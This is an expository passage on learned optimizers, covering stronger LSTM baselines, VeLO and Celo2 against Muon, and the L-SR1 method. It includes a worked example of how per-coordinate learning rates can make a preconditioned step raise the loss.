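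Comparisons of this kind depend heavily on how well researchers trained or tuned each method. In *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) retrained the simple LSTM optimizer from 2016. They started with short runs and lengthened them in stages, from 100 steps to 200, 500 and 1,000, moving on only while results on even longer runs kept improving. They also had the LSTM imitate hand-written optimizers part of the time. With this training, the 2016 design beat newer, much more complicated ones on several tasks. The complicated designs had seemed better partly because nobody had trained the simple one well. Readable systems may also look worse than they are, because they have often had less tuning than their competitors.

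The computing needed to learn a rule has since fallen. VeLO's training took roughly 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2's, although the chips differ. Accuracy has improved less. Even with the ELO training method, Celo2 leads only on smaller language models, and the hand-written Muon is still ahead at 1.3 billion parameters. Someone who trains a large model with a readable rule therefore gives up little or no performance at present, though this could change if learned rules' lead on small models extends to large ones.

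Learned rules do better in some specialized tasks, where engineers solve many similar problems. *L-SR1* (Lifshitz, Zuler and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned optimizer on recovering the three-dimensional shape of a person's body from a single photograph. It outperformed both classical optimizers and other learned ones, using a small network and no labelled training data.

L-SR1 keeps much of the structure of a classical method that estimates the curvature of the loss. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix

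P = I + Σ vvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and small networks supply the vectors v. With a single learning rate, such a matrix always gives a direction in which the loss falls, at least for short enough steps. But L-SR1 also learns a separate rate for every coordinate, and the two together can lead uphill.

For example, let v = (2, 2) and let the gradient be (1, −0.5). Then P turns the gradient into (3, 1.5). With a learning rate of 0.01 for both coordinates, the step is (−0.03, −0.015), and the loss changes by about

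1 × (−0.03) + (−0.5) × (−0.015) = −0.0225.

If the second coordinate has a learning rate of 0.1 instead, the step is (−0.03, −0.15), and the loss changes by about

−0.03 + 0.075 = 0.045,

so it rises. Lifshitz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has no guarantee of descent. They kept the separate rates because their tests favored them over a single one, and they rely on training and experiments to show that the loss falls in practice.
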